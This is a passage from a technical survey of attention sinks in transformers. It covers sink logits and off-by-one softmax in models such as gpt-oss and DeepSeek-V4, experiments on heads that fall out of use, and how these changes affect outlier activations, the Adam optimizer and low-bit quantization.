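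Xiaomi's later *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) keeps the 128-token windows and refers to an earlier report for details of the text model. It probably keeps the sink logits too, though its architecture overview doesn't mention them.

DeepSeek uses the same formula in both models of its V4 family, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters and accept a million tokens. Their layers merge groups of tokens into compressed entries and attend to those, along with the most recent uncompressed tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues for the formula and says its purpose is to let each head's total attention differ from one and even come close to zero. Its description of the formula includes no ablation.

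An empty slot may also be more useful in V4 than in an ordinary transformer, because each entry in V4 serves as both key and value, and the model normalizes its length just before the attention step. An ordinary sink has a key that attracts queries and a value vector close to zero, but a single normalized vector cannot be both. A head could still use an entry as a sink if the next matrix ignored that entry's direction, but an empty slot is much simpler. DeepSeek does not make this argument.

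Sink logits have also become a default in some research on architecture. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) puts them in every softmax layer of the models it compares, to reduce first-token sinks, and starts each $b$ at zero. That makes a new head identical to one with off-by-one softmax. It also gives $b$ little influence at first. If $p$ is the slot's weight and $y_i$ the head's output, then

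$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial b}=-p\,y_i$$

With 128 tokens at a logit of 0, $p$ is 0.8%, and with 4,096 tokens it is 0.02%. In layers with full attention, a head may therefore learn to lower its logits before $b$ has much effect, and some heads may never use $b$ much.

Other developers tested learned sinks and decided against them. StepFun, another Chinese company, compared a learned sink with a gate that multiplies each head's output by a number computed from the current token. It trained two models with 100 billion parameters and mostly 512-token windows. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model with the gate scored higher on all six benchmarks, averaging 64.4 against 62.5, and StepFun adopted the gate. StepFun calls the alternative a "sink token", but its description of a learned sink that doesn't depend on the data suggests a design close to OpenAI's. The comparison didn't include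 a model with neither mechanism, so it can't show whether the sink helped. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that MiniMax also tested a sink logit like OpenAI's and left it out of its final design.

### Heads that fall out of use

A head with a sink logit can learn to output almost nothing on nearly every token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* investigates how often this happens. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. The router can come to send most tokens to the same few experts. The paper, from Peking University, treats attention heads as experts and the gate as their router.

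They define a head's importance as its average gate value over all tokens, which is one minus the average weight on the slot. In both gpt-oss models, a small set of heads had high importance on 500 grade-school mathematics problems, while many others were almost inactive. The imbalance was greater in the larger model. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern when they used the weight on the first token in place of the weight on the slot, so sink logits did not cause it.

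The imbalance grew during training and then levelled off. A likely reason is that the gate scales the gradient as well as the output. When a head is 95% closed, its value vectors receive only a twentieth of the usual gradient, so the head learns slowly and creates little pressure during training to open the gate.

To counter this, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss. Each layer's penalty is proportional to the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of its heads' importance. They trained models of three sizes on web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. Each cell gives the loss in bits per byte (lower is better) and then the average score on ten tasks.

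| Parameters | Standard softmax | Sink logit | Standard softmax with penalty | Sink logit with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.8152 / 39.5 | 0.8123 / 40.3 | 0.8123 / 40.8 | 0.8116 / 41.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.7591 / 42.6 | 0.7583 / 43.3 | 0.7562 / 43.4 | 0.7567 / 43.8 |
| 2 billion | 0.7243 / 45.5 | 0.7226 / 46.4 | 0.7198 / 46.8 | 0.7202 / 46.5 |

Without the penalty, sink logits lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.1% to 0.4%. The task scores are noisy, though the paper presents them as a consistent advantage. At 1 billion parameters, the model with sink logits is ahead, but it would be slightly behind without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the standard model scored 47%, worse than guessing. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model with sink logits scored half as high as the standard model.

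The penalty lowered the loss in all six comparisons, but sink logits no longer had an advantage in the two larger sizes when it was used. Most of these differences are small enough that repeating the training runs could change the ranking.

A head with low average importance may still be useful, because a head that handles one rare construction should output nothing on almost all other text. In the 2-billion-parameter models, however, the same few heads dominated on different datasets, which fits the other heads being underused better than it fits them being specialised. The paper also cites earlier findings that some models keep their accuracy with more than a quarter of their heads switched off.

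The measure can also miss abstention because it counts only the weight on the slot. The researchers note that in DeepSeek-V4 the first token still receives substantial attention alongside the sink logit, so a head there may be less active than one would infer from its gate.

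## Where the attention goes once there is an empty slot

Measurements on trained models consistently show that heads put a large share of their attention weight on the empty slot, but the results differ on what happens to the first token. DeepSeek-V4 has both an empty slot and a first-token sink, so adding a slot does not always remove the sink.

### Models that differ only in the sink logit

Wang ran the best-controlled comparison, on GPT-2-style models with about 10, 50, 124 and 350 million parameters, not counting embeddings. For each size and each of three random seeds, Wang trained versions that differed only in their attention formula, starting from the same weights and using the same web text in the same order.

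The table shows the two larger sizes for one seed, and the same measurements on gpt-oss-20b. The last column gives the average length of the first token's value vector divided by the average length of the value vectors from the fifth token onward. A ratio well below 1 indicates a sink used for abstention.

| Model | Weight on the slot | First token's share of the remaining weight | Relative length of its value vector |
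|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, standard softmax | none | 6.0% | 0.42 |
| 124M, sink logit | 31% | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 350M, standard softmax | none | 11.1% | 0.36 |
| 350M, sink logit | 53% | 0.7% | 1.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 128-token windows | 48% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b, full attention | 34% | 6.4% | 1.31 |

In Wang's own models, the sink logit removes the first-token sink. The first token's shares of attention, 0.5% and 0.7%, are no more than the 0.73% it would receive on average if every token in a 1,024-token text spread its attention evenly. With averages this low, at most one of the 124M model's 144 heads could be giving the first token more than half of its weight. The value vectors recover too, since heads no longer need to use the first token to output nothing.

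But the slot takes far more weight than the sink did. At 124M it gets 31%, compared with 6% for the first token in the standard model. Much of the difference comes from tokens with short value vectors. For each head and text, Wang selected the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors. These received 36% of the attention at 124M and 46% at 350M in the standard model, but 20% and 13% with a sink logit. The latter figures are about 28% of the weight on real tokens at both sizes, close to the 25% expected by chance. Standard heads apparently also kept their output small by spreading weight over many tokens that contribute little, which measuring only the first token would miss.

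Wang tested this by corrupting the short value vectors with material from unrelated texts. At a moderate level of corruption, prediction loss rose by 0.110 in the standard 124M model and by 0.021 in the model with sink logits. A difference of about this size is expected from the second model's lower weight on those tokens, because halving the corruption in the standard model cut the increase in loss to a sixth.

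The average attention weight on the empty slot rises from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million, although the improvement in loss does not rise steadily with it. Heads learn to use the slot during training, since an untrained model puts only about 1% of its attention there. The increase could be due to longer training just as easily as to model size, because the largest models trained on 5.8 billion tokens and the smallest on 0.2 billion.

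Wang trained with off-by-one softmax only at the smallest model size and does not report where the attention went. Kaul and colleagues measured this and found that attention to the first token fell sharply.

### The same measurement on gpt-oss-20b

Wang ran gpt-oss-20b on eight blocks of Wikipedia text, each 1,024 tokens long. The layers with 128-token windows put nearly half their attention weight on the slot, which is strong evidence that a production model uses it. Their low first-token share is weaker evidence of the slot's effect, because seven eighths of the tokens in each block cannot see the first token in these layers, and an even spread over the visible tokens would give it only about 0.5%. Gu and colleagues also found that small windows prevent first-token sinks in models with standard softmax, and that the oldest token still in the window does not become a sink instead. The window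 layers of gpt-oss might therefore have had no sink even without a slot.

The average sink logit in a layer ranges from 1.1 to 4.1 and is higher in the full-attention layers. If a head could attend to 128 tokens with logits of 0, even a sink logit of 4.1 would give the slot only 32% of the attention. To reach 48%, heads in the window layers have probably also learned to lower the tokens' logits, as they would have to with off-by-one softmax.

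In the full-attention layers, the first token gets nearly nine times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Six of the twelve layers account for most of this, each giving the first token 9% to 17% of the weight on real tokens. The token's value vectors in those six layers are 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as usual, and Wang concludes that the heads use the first token for its content, not as a way to output nothing.

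The lengths of the value vectors are evidence against ordinary abstention, since attention to a long value vector adds something to the residual stream. But they don't show that the heads get any information about the text. The first token attends only to itself, so its value vectors contain no information about later tokens. A head that regularly gives the first token a tenth of its attention must be getting either the identity of that token or something close to a constant.

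### MiniMax's pilot model

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes a less successful trial, in which MiniMax added a sink logit like OpenAI's to a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for each token. In this design, a small index network selects blocks of tokens, and the heads attend only to those blocks.

The slot absorbed most of the sink-like attention in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on tasks for AI agents did not consistently improve. MiniMax dropped the sink logit because it added parameters and complexity without fully removing the sink.

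Wang's averages and MiniMax's examples of individual heads are hard to compare directly, but they may not conflict. In a gpt-oss layer that gives the first token 17% of its weight, as many as 21 of the 64 heads could each give it more than half of theirs. gpt-oss could therefore have the same mixture of heads that MiniMax saw.

It would not fit in Wang's 124M model, where the sink was already weak in the standard version. That version gave the first token 6% of its attention, whereas Llama-3-8B gives it about two thirds. A weak sink in a small model may be much easier to replace than a strong one, so Wang's near-complete removal of the sink may not carry over to large models with full attention.

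### Why the slot's value has to be zero

Gu and colleagues tested the slot more directly by changing what it adds to the output. They trained models of about 60 million parameters in which each head had an extra entry with a learned key and a fixed value vector. With standard softmax, 18% of heads had a first-token sink, meaning an average weight above 0.3. With the extra entry, the result depended on the length of its value vector:

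| Length of the extra value vector | Heads with a sink on the extra entry | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

When the extra slot adds nothing to the output, heads use it instead of the first token. As its contribution grows, they go back to the first token, whose value vector the model can learn to shrink. Validation loss stayed at 3.71 or 3.72, so the models performed equally well with either sink. This is very good evidence that heads need somewhere to put weight without changing the residual stream. As in Wang's models, many more heads used the slot than had used the first token.

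A zero value also makes it easier for heads to share an entry. When all the heads in a layer shared one learned key with a zero value, only 0.2% of heads had a first-token sink. When they shared a learned value vector as well as the key, 12.4% did. Sharing the value vector, rather than the key, therefore caused most of the sink's return to the first token.

In the talk slides *Demystifying Attention Sink in LLMs and its Applications to Architecture Design*, Gu compares this learned key with off-by-one softmax and with gpt-oss's single number per head. Gu suggests that the fixed logit of zero in off-by-one softmax may already be enough, and that a slot is especially useful in models with window layers. The higher slot weight in gpt-oss's window layers is consistent with the second suggestion.

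### A proof that standard softmax needs a sink

For heads that act only occasionally, ordinary softmax makes a sink unavoidable. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved this for a simple task. Each sequence begins with a special token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the special one, and at every other position it must output zero. Real heads behave similarly. One in the language model Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

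The theorem for a single attention layer covers any model whose worst-case error is small enough. For any chosen tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight on the first token satisfies

$$a_{i1}\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at every position $i$ other than the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, away from the trigger, a head gives noticeable weight to ordinary tokens. Its output there has to be almost zero, so the value vectors of those tokens must be almost zero too. But at the trigger the head has to compute the average from those same value vectors, so they can't be. Only the special token can have a value vector of zero without spoiling the average, so away from the trigger the weight has to go to that token.

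The result is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must have such a sink at one or more positions. In Ran-Milo's experiments on models with four layers of four heads each, some heads formed strong sinks and others formed none.

The theorem holds even if the weights don't sum to one, as long as their total stays above some fixed positive number and adding a token never increases the weight on another. Experiments by Gu and colleagues fit this well. Fixing the total at 0.2 instead of 1 lowered the share of heads with a sink from 18% to 9%. With sigmoid attention the share was 0.4%, and normalizing the sigmoid weights to sum to one raised it to 30%.

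The theorem does not cover off-by-one softmax or sink logits, because their total weight can approach zero. A head with off-by-one softmax could solve the task without a sink. For example, it could give every token a logit of −10 away from the trigger. At the trigger, it could give a logit of 10 to each token it should average and −10 to the special token. With sequences of 16 tokens, as in Ran-Milo's experiments, the total weight would be below 0.001 away from the trigger and above 0.999 at the trigger. The theorem still covers clipped softmax on short sequences, where the total weight cannot reach zero. With the setting that failed on OPT, this means sequences of up to 43 tokens.

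Ran-Milo's result explains why standard heads form sinks, and it suggests that merely penalising attention to the first token would move the sink elsewhere. It gives no reason to expect a sink to remain once the head has an empty slot.

### Sinks that add something

This may be because some sinks do more than absorb unused attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes sinks that let a head output nothing from sinks that broadcast, which means adding the same vector to many tokens. Both appear as a bright vertical stripe in an attention map, so the paper uses value vectors and head outputs to tell them apart.

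If a head abstains through a sink, the sink's value vector has to be short. Suppose that the sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, that the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V$. The length of the sink's value vector $v_s$ then has an upper limit:

$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the sink gets 95% of the weight, no value vector is longer than 1 and the output is no longer than 0.02, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.074 long. A broadcasting sink, by contrast, has a value vector of ordinary length. Because nearly all tokens receive the same vector, their outputs differ mainly in scale, so the matrix of outputs has a rank close to one.

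The researchers found both abstaining and broadcasting sinks in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs of rank close to one. Setting the sinks' value vectors to zero confirmed the difference, changing the final image representation substantially for broadcasting sinks but very little for abstaining ones.

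Replacing a broadcasting sink's value vector with one from a different image did much less damage than replacing it with the value vector of an ordinary patch. So the sinks in the tested heads mostly broadcast a constant rather than information about the particular image.

An empty slot has a value of zero, so it cannot replace such a sink. If language models use the first token in the same way, that could explain why this token has long value vectors in six gpt-oss layers. Wang measured only the length of those vectors, and testing this explanation would require swapping them between texts.

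Giving heads another way to abstain may even increase broadcasting. In a vision transformer trained from scratch, a gate on the head's output reduced abstaining sinks from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for shared information and penalizing sharing through attention reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53. These experiments did not include sink logits or language models, so they support the explanation only by analogy.

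Models with fewer sinks were also not always more accurate. The version with the separate pathway and the penalty but no gate had only 0.04 broadcasting sinks per image, but its ImageNet accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 60.2% for the unmodified model.

Sinks could also persist because the sink logit has little influence early in training. A head may form a first-token sink before the slot becomes useful and then keep it, as heads with Elastic-Softmax did. We cannot distinguish this explanation from broadcasting in MiniMax's trial, because MiniMax did not report the first token's value vectors in the heads that kept their sink.

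### Reading attention maps

For people who study attention maps, the empty slot makes part of a head's abstention directly measurable. In a standard model, high weight on the first token may mean abstention or broadcasting, and heads can also abstain by spreading weight over many short value vectors. With a slot, the weight that goes to no token is a single number for each head and position:

$$p_i=1-\sum_j w_{ij}$$

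Software can easily hide the slot's weight. Wang notes that Hugging Face's gpt-oss code drops the slot's column after the softmax, so the weights it returns sum to less than one. A plot of those weights doesn't show the slot, and the reader has to subtract their sum from one to recover its weight. Tools that assume each row sums to one can give misleading results. Suppose a head puts 98% of its weight on the slot, 1.5% on one token and 0.5% on another. If a tool rescales the row without the slot, the two tokens appear to get 75% and 25%, and a head that is almost switched off looks strongly focused. Measures of how concentrated the attention is, such as entropy, are also misleading if they leave out the slot.

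Comparisons between models also depend on whether percentages include the slot. Wang's first-token figures are shares of the weight on real tokens. In the 124M model, 31% of all the weight is on the slot, so the 0.5% reported for the first token is about 0.3% of the total.

When a first-token sink remains, as in DeepSeek-V4 and some of MiniMax's heads, a low slot weight does not show that a head is active. Checking whether it is active requires looking at the value vectors or measuring the norm of the head's output.

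## Whether these changes remove outlier activations

Miller's main prediction was that off-by-one softmax would remove outlier activations. In experiments since 2023, adding an empty slot has usually shrunk or removed the massive activations at the first token, but the outlier dimensions, which hold large values at most tokens, have remained.

### The first trials

Weights & Biases ran the earliest published trial within weeks of Miller's post. It trained Llama-style models with 15 million and 110 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories, and recorded the kurtosis and the largest value of each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. Neither measure differed significantly between the softmax functions, and Weights & Biases drew no firm conclusion.

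The trial was too weak to count against Miller's claim. The larger model had diverged with 1 in the denominator, so it ran with 0.001 instead, which leaves almost no weight for the slot that lets a head output nothing. With 256 tokens at a logit of 0, the slot gets 0.0004% of the weight. For it to get half, the tokens' logits would all have to fall to about −12.5, compared with −5.5 for a true off-by-one softmax. The post shows no kurtosis results for the 15-million-parameter model.

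Another programmer adapted a GPT-2 training script to compare the two functions, but released the code without results. The script measured the kurtosis of the model's weights, and the programmer left measuring activations and perplexity for later.

### Off-by-one softmax at the first token and elsewhere

Kaul and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly. They trained GPT-2-style models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a Llama-style model with 130 million, on web text in sequences of 256 tokens. The 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained on 42 billion tokens, about twenty times as many as the models in *Systematic Outliers* were trained on. None of the models had bias terms in their feed-forward layers, and their normalization used one learned scale for the whole vector instead of one for each coordinate.

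To separate the effect of the softmax from that of the optimizer, they trained each of the smaller models in four versions, combining standard or off-by-one softmax with either Adam or their own optimizer, OrthoAdam. The table shows the two models with 130 million parameters. "First token leads" is how often the first token gets more attention than any other, counted over every head and position. Kurtosis and the largest activation are measured on the residual stream and averaged over layers.

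| Model | Softmax | Optimizer | First token leads | Kurtosis: first token / others | Largest activation: first token / others | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Standard | Adam | 52.7% | 515 / 142 | 7,018 / 1,015 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 | Off-by-one | Adam | 2.4% | 175 / 144 | 1,134 / 968 | 22.7 |
| GPT-2 | Standard | OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 446 / 20 | 4,285 / 433 | 23.1 |
| GPT-2 | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 1.9% | 10 / 7 | 318 / 262 | 22.8 |
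| Llama | Standard | Adam | 10.5% | 435 / 170 | 4,623 / 1,627 | 17.4 |
| Llama | Off-by-one | Adam | 1.6% | 208 / 181 | 1,340 / 1,230 | 17.2 |
| Llama | Standard | OrthoAdam | 10.3% | 436 / 170 | 4,686 / 1,629 | 17.4 |
| Llama | Off-by-one | OrthoAdam | 1.7% | 4 / 7 | 161 / 157 | 17.3 |

In GPT-2, off-by-one softmax reduces the first token's largest activation sixfold, to about the level of the other tokens, whose activations barely change. OrthoAdam lowers kurtosis at the other tokens from 142 to 20 but leaves the first token's activations extreme. The 60-million-parameter model shows the same pattern, with off-by-one softmax lowering first-token kurtosis from 314 to 106 while kurtosis at the other tokens goes from 78 to 81.

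Off-by-one softmax therefore removes most of what sets the first token apart, which corresponds to the massive activations, but leaves the outlier dimensions in place. Miller's prediction holds only for the massive activations.

The change also did not reduce quality. When off-by-one softmax was the only change, perplexity fell by about 1% in the three small models. Separate training runs could differ by close to that much, but all three models improved.

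The paper's best-known figures, given in its abstract, are a fall in attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3% and a fall in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. These figures come from the model with 1.4 billion parameters, which used off-by-one softmax and OrthoAdam together. At 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the study compares only models with both changes and models with neither. Su and colleagues nevertheless credit the fall to 3.3% to off-by-one softmax alone. The percentages measure how often the first token receives the most attention, not its share of all attention. That share fell from 46% to 4% between two GPT-2 models that differed only in the softmax.

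The first-token kurtosis of 1,657 is also partly due to the model's width. The kurtosis of a vector with $D$ coordinates cannot be much above $D$, and it approaches $D$ when one coordinate is far larger than the rest. The four GPT-2 models have 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 coordinates, and their first-token kurtosis with standard softmax and Adam is 314, 515, 820 and 1,657. These values are between 60% and 82% of the maximum, so most of the growth with model size comes from the wider vectors.

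### The Adam optimizer as a second cause

Kaul and colleagues blame Adam for the outliers that off-by-one softmax leaves behind. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square, and then takes a step of size

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ gives parameters with small gradients much larger steps than they would otherwise take. If two parameters have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both equally far.

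This makes Adam sensitive to the choice of coordinates. If one rotates all the parameters by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a matrix that preserves lengths and angles), the steps of plain gradient descent rotate with them. Adam's steps do not, because squaring each coordinate after a rotation gives a different result from rotating the squares:

$$(Qg)\odot(Qg)\neq Q\,(g\odot g)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Outlier dimensions are large values that appear in the same coordinates in every text, so a training method that treats coordinates individually could plausibly cause them.

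To test it, Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters using several optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all parameters, and its momentum version averages recent gradients. RMSProp keeps only an average of the squared gradients.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
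| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

The SGD models needed eight times as many training steps as the others. The one trained with momentum reached a lower perplexity than the Adam model in the table and still had a kurtosis of only 5, so having learned less is unlikely to explain its lack of outliers. The one trained without momentum is a much worse model, so its low kurtosis is less informative.

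Every model in the table used off-by-one softmax. The comparison therefore shows that Adam produces outliers even when heads can output nothing, but not whether SGD would produce them with standard softmax, where heads still need a sink.

Kaul and colleagues also looked for the cause of the outliers in a standard GPT-2 model. In the last matrix of each feed-forward layer, the coordinates with unusually large weights had unusually small averages of squared gradients. They interpret this as Adam taking oversized steps where gradients are small. *Systematic Outliers* reports that in LLaMA2-7B the coordinates with extreme weights matched those with outlier activations in every case, but it attributes both to softmax.

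The causation could also start from the outlier. Take a vector of 768 coordinates in which one has the value $A$ and the rest have a typical size of 1. Normalization without the learned scale turns $A$ into

$$f(A)=\frac{\sqrt{768}\,A}{\sqrt{A^2+767}},\qquad f'(A)=\frac{767\sqrt{768}}{(A^2+767)^{3/2}}$$

The slope is about 1 at $A=1$ but 0.019 at $A=100$, so a coordinate that is already large receives about a fiftieth of the gradient through this route. Under SGD it would almost stop growing. Adam cancels most of this slowdown because it divides by the typical size of the gradient. If this is right, Adam may not start the outliers, but it may remove a limit on their growth.

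### What OrthoAdam does

OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a random orthogonal matrix that stays fixed throughout training. It computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, then rotates the step back.

Take the two gradients of 1 and 0.01 again, and rotate them by the matrix

$$Q=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotated gradients are 0.714 and 0.700. Adam's first step is 1 in both rotated coordinates, in units of the learning rate. Rotating back gives steps of 1.41 and 0, so nearly all of the movement now goes to the parameter with the large gradient. With thousands of parameters and a random rotation, no coordinate is likely to have an unusually small average, so none gets an unusually large step.

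Together, the two changes slowed training of the 130-million-parameter model from 7.5 to 6.0 steps per second and increased memory use by about 3%.

A model can still produce very long vectors when its kurtosis is near 3. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters and both changes, the average largest activation at the first token was 182 while kurtosis was 3.1. If 2,048 values follow a normal distribution and the largest is 182, a typical one must be around 50. Kurtosis depends on individual coordinates, so it cannot detect a large component that points in a random direction and is spread over all of them. This hardly matters for 8-bit storage, because rounding errors also depend on individual coordinates.

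### Whether the two causes are unrelated

Kaul and colleagues conclude that first-token attention and outlier activations are unrelated and need separate solutions. In GPT-2, this fairly describes the outlier dimensions but not the first token, where changing only the softmax cut the largest activation from 7,018 to 1,134. They also say a link with attention is plausible for the most extreme outliers at the first token.

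Their Llama-style model is a bigger problem for the claim. Kurtosis at tokens after the first was 170 with standard softmax and Adam, 181 with off-by-one softmax alone, 170 with OrthoAdam alone, and 7 with both changes. If Adam were the only cause of the outlier dimensions, replacing it should have been enough. The outliers more likely have two causes, either of which can produce them alone, so removing only one would not help.

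A shorter set of GPT-2 runs, each on 5 billion tokens, shows a third condition. All of these models used OrthoAdam.

| Softmax | Normalization | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one | One learned scale for the whole vector | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| Standard | One learned scale for the whole vector | 323 | 726 |
| Off-by-one | One learned scale per coordinate | 381 | 737 |
| Off-by-one | LayerNorm | 188 | 515 |

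The Llama results are better evidence than the table's second row on whether the two phenomena are related. In that row, going back to standard softmax raises kurtosis from 3 to 323, which seems to refute the claim that they are unrelated. But the table gives only one kurtosis per model, without separating the first token from the others. In the longer runs, the same combination had a kurtosis of 446 at the first token and 20 elsewhere, so the 323 may mainly describe the first token, where a link with attention is not in dispute.

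The third and fourth rows use the normalization of ordinary models such as Llama, which has a separate learned scale for each coordinate. With off-by-one softmax, kurtosis in these rows was 381 under OrthoAdam and 230 under Adam. One therefore can't expect OrthoAdam to work when it is simply added to a standard architecture. Kaul and colleagues explain this by noting that separate scales, like Adam, treat coordinates individually.

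### Accuracy at low bit widths

Combining both changes makes simple low-bit storage work very well. In the table, "coarse" 8-bit storage uses one scale per tensor, including for the layer outputs, while "fine" storage uses separate scales for channels. The 4-bit column gives results with only the weights converted. All figures are perplexities.

| Model | Changes | Full precision | 8-bit, coarse | 8-bit, fine | 4-bit weights |
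|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | Neither | 22.89 | 46.49 | 23.07 | 680 |
| | Both | 22.78 | 23.21 | 22.83 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | Neither | 13.44 | 45.05 | 13.68 | 3,578 |
| | Both | 13.33 | 13.45 | 13.34 | 13.6 |
| Llama, 130M | Neither | 17.39 | 43.61 | 17.69 | 21.5 |
| | Both | 17.31 | 20.85 | 17.38 | 19.7 |

The benefit depends heavily on how coarse the conversion is. With fine 8-bit storage, the unchanged 1.4-billion-parameter model loses only 0.24 points, so the changes can recover little. In the 60- and 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, the modified versions still lost no more than about 0.6 points under the coarse scheme when training texts grew to 1,024 tokens.

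These results don't test Miller's prediction about compression, because Kaul and colleagues didn't convert any model trained with both off-by-one softmax and Adam. Such a model still has outlier dimensions, so it could easily perform almost as badly as the standard model under the coarse scheme.

The 4-bit results also depend on the spread of the weights rather than on outlier activations. Quantizing only the weights fails when some are far larger than others in the same channel. For example, the standard Llama-style model's activations had about the same kurtosis as those of the GPT-2 model of equal size, but 4-bit weights raised its perplexity by only 4 points, compared with 657 for the GPT-2 model.

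The differences persisted after further training. Kaul and colleagues fine-tuned the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. With coarse 8-bit storage, the standard version then had a perplexity of 31.0 and the modified one 18.3. The modified model's kurtosis was still close to 3. In Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning changed first-token kurtosis only from 1,227 to 1,228.

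### Learned slots and massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested off-by-one softmax half a year before Kaul and colleagues, with a less favourable result. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), they trained several GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each, changing only how the heads could obtain a constant contribution.

Massive activations disappeared when each head had an extra learned key and an extra learned value vector. Most attention then went to the extra key, even in the first layer, and the largest activations grew gradually with depth instead of jumping. Massive activations remained in a model with a learned sink token at the start of each text and in the off-by-one model, where the extra key and value are both zero. Adding a learned vector to the head's output without involving the softmax didn't remove them, and neither did extending the queries and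 keys by one learned coordinate.

The standard model, the model with a sink token and the model with the learned key and value all had the same validation score, 3.04, so removing massive activations did no visible harm. Sun and colleagues call this score perplexity, but a value that low is almost certainly the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.

Much of the apparent conflict between the off-by-one result and Kaul and colleagues' findings arises because the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations were gone, while Kaul and colleagues measured how much they shrank. A first-token value that fell from 7,018 to 1,134 would still exceed Sun and colleagues' threshold of 100, and would count as massive if it were also about 1,000 times the median. The closest match between the two studies is a pair of short GPT-2 runs by Kaul and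 colleagues with LayerNorm and Adam, in which off-by-one softmax lowered the largest activation from 1,104 to 649 and kurtosis only from 264 to 245. A plot of the largest values in such a model would still show outliers.

The result is harder to reconcile with *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. That study used the same public GPT-2 code and the same amount of training, and it also found that a learned key and value removed the outliers. It explained this by saying that the head needs a way to scale down what it reads from the text. Off-by-one softmax provides one, so by this account it should have removed the outliers too. *Systematic Outliers* did not include off-by-one softmax among its variants.

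Perhaps the slot helps only if a head can easily learn to use it. A head with a learned key can move weight to the slot by adjusting one vector, which every query in every text helps to train. A head with a fixed logit of 0 has to lower the logits of all real tokens together. Both start with almost no weight on the slot, so the head that learns faster has a better chance of using it before sinks form. The learned value vector is another possible reason, because it lets the head add a constant without a sink. A model with a learned key and a value of zero would separate these explanations, but Sun and colleagues did not train one.

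Softpick, which replaces softmax with a rectified function whose weights need not sum to one, succeeded more clearly. In the survey by Su and colleagues, 340-million-parameter models that use Softpick have no heads with a sink and no massive activations.

Luo and colleagues use off-by-one softmax to suppress outliers in models with attention residuals, but their results don't transfer easily to ordinary models. In their models, each layer receives a mixture of earlier layers' outputs, and they replaced the softmax in both this mixture and the attention heads. The change to the mixture lets a layer take less from all earlier layers. Ordinary models have no such mixture, so they wouldn't get any benefit that comes from changing it.

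### Massive activations in gpt-oss

The best evidence from a large model is in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, where Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same texts through four models and averaged the size of each residual-stream coordinate over all layers.

| Model | Way to abstain | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | First-token sink | Yes, above 1,000 | Yes |
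| DeepSeek-V3 | First-token sink | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gate on each head's output | None prominent, largest value 38.5 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Sink logit | None | Yes |

In gpt-oss, no token had extreme values in particular coordinates, but some coordinates were consistently large at all tokens. Kaul and colleagues found the same pattern in small models with off-by-one softmax, but it is clearer in gpt-oss because the massive activations are gone rather than just smaller.

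Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that massive activations serve to give a sink token a key that attracts queries. With a learned term in the softmax denominator, no real token needs such a key.

The comparison cannot prove that the sink logit is responsible, because the four models differ in many ways besides attention. Still, the explanation predicts which outliers should disappear and which should remain, and gpt-oss matches that prediction.

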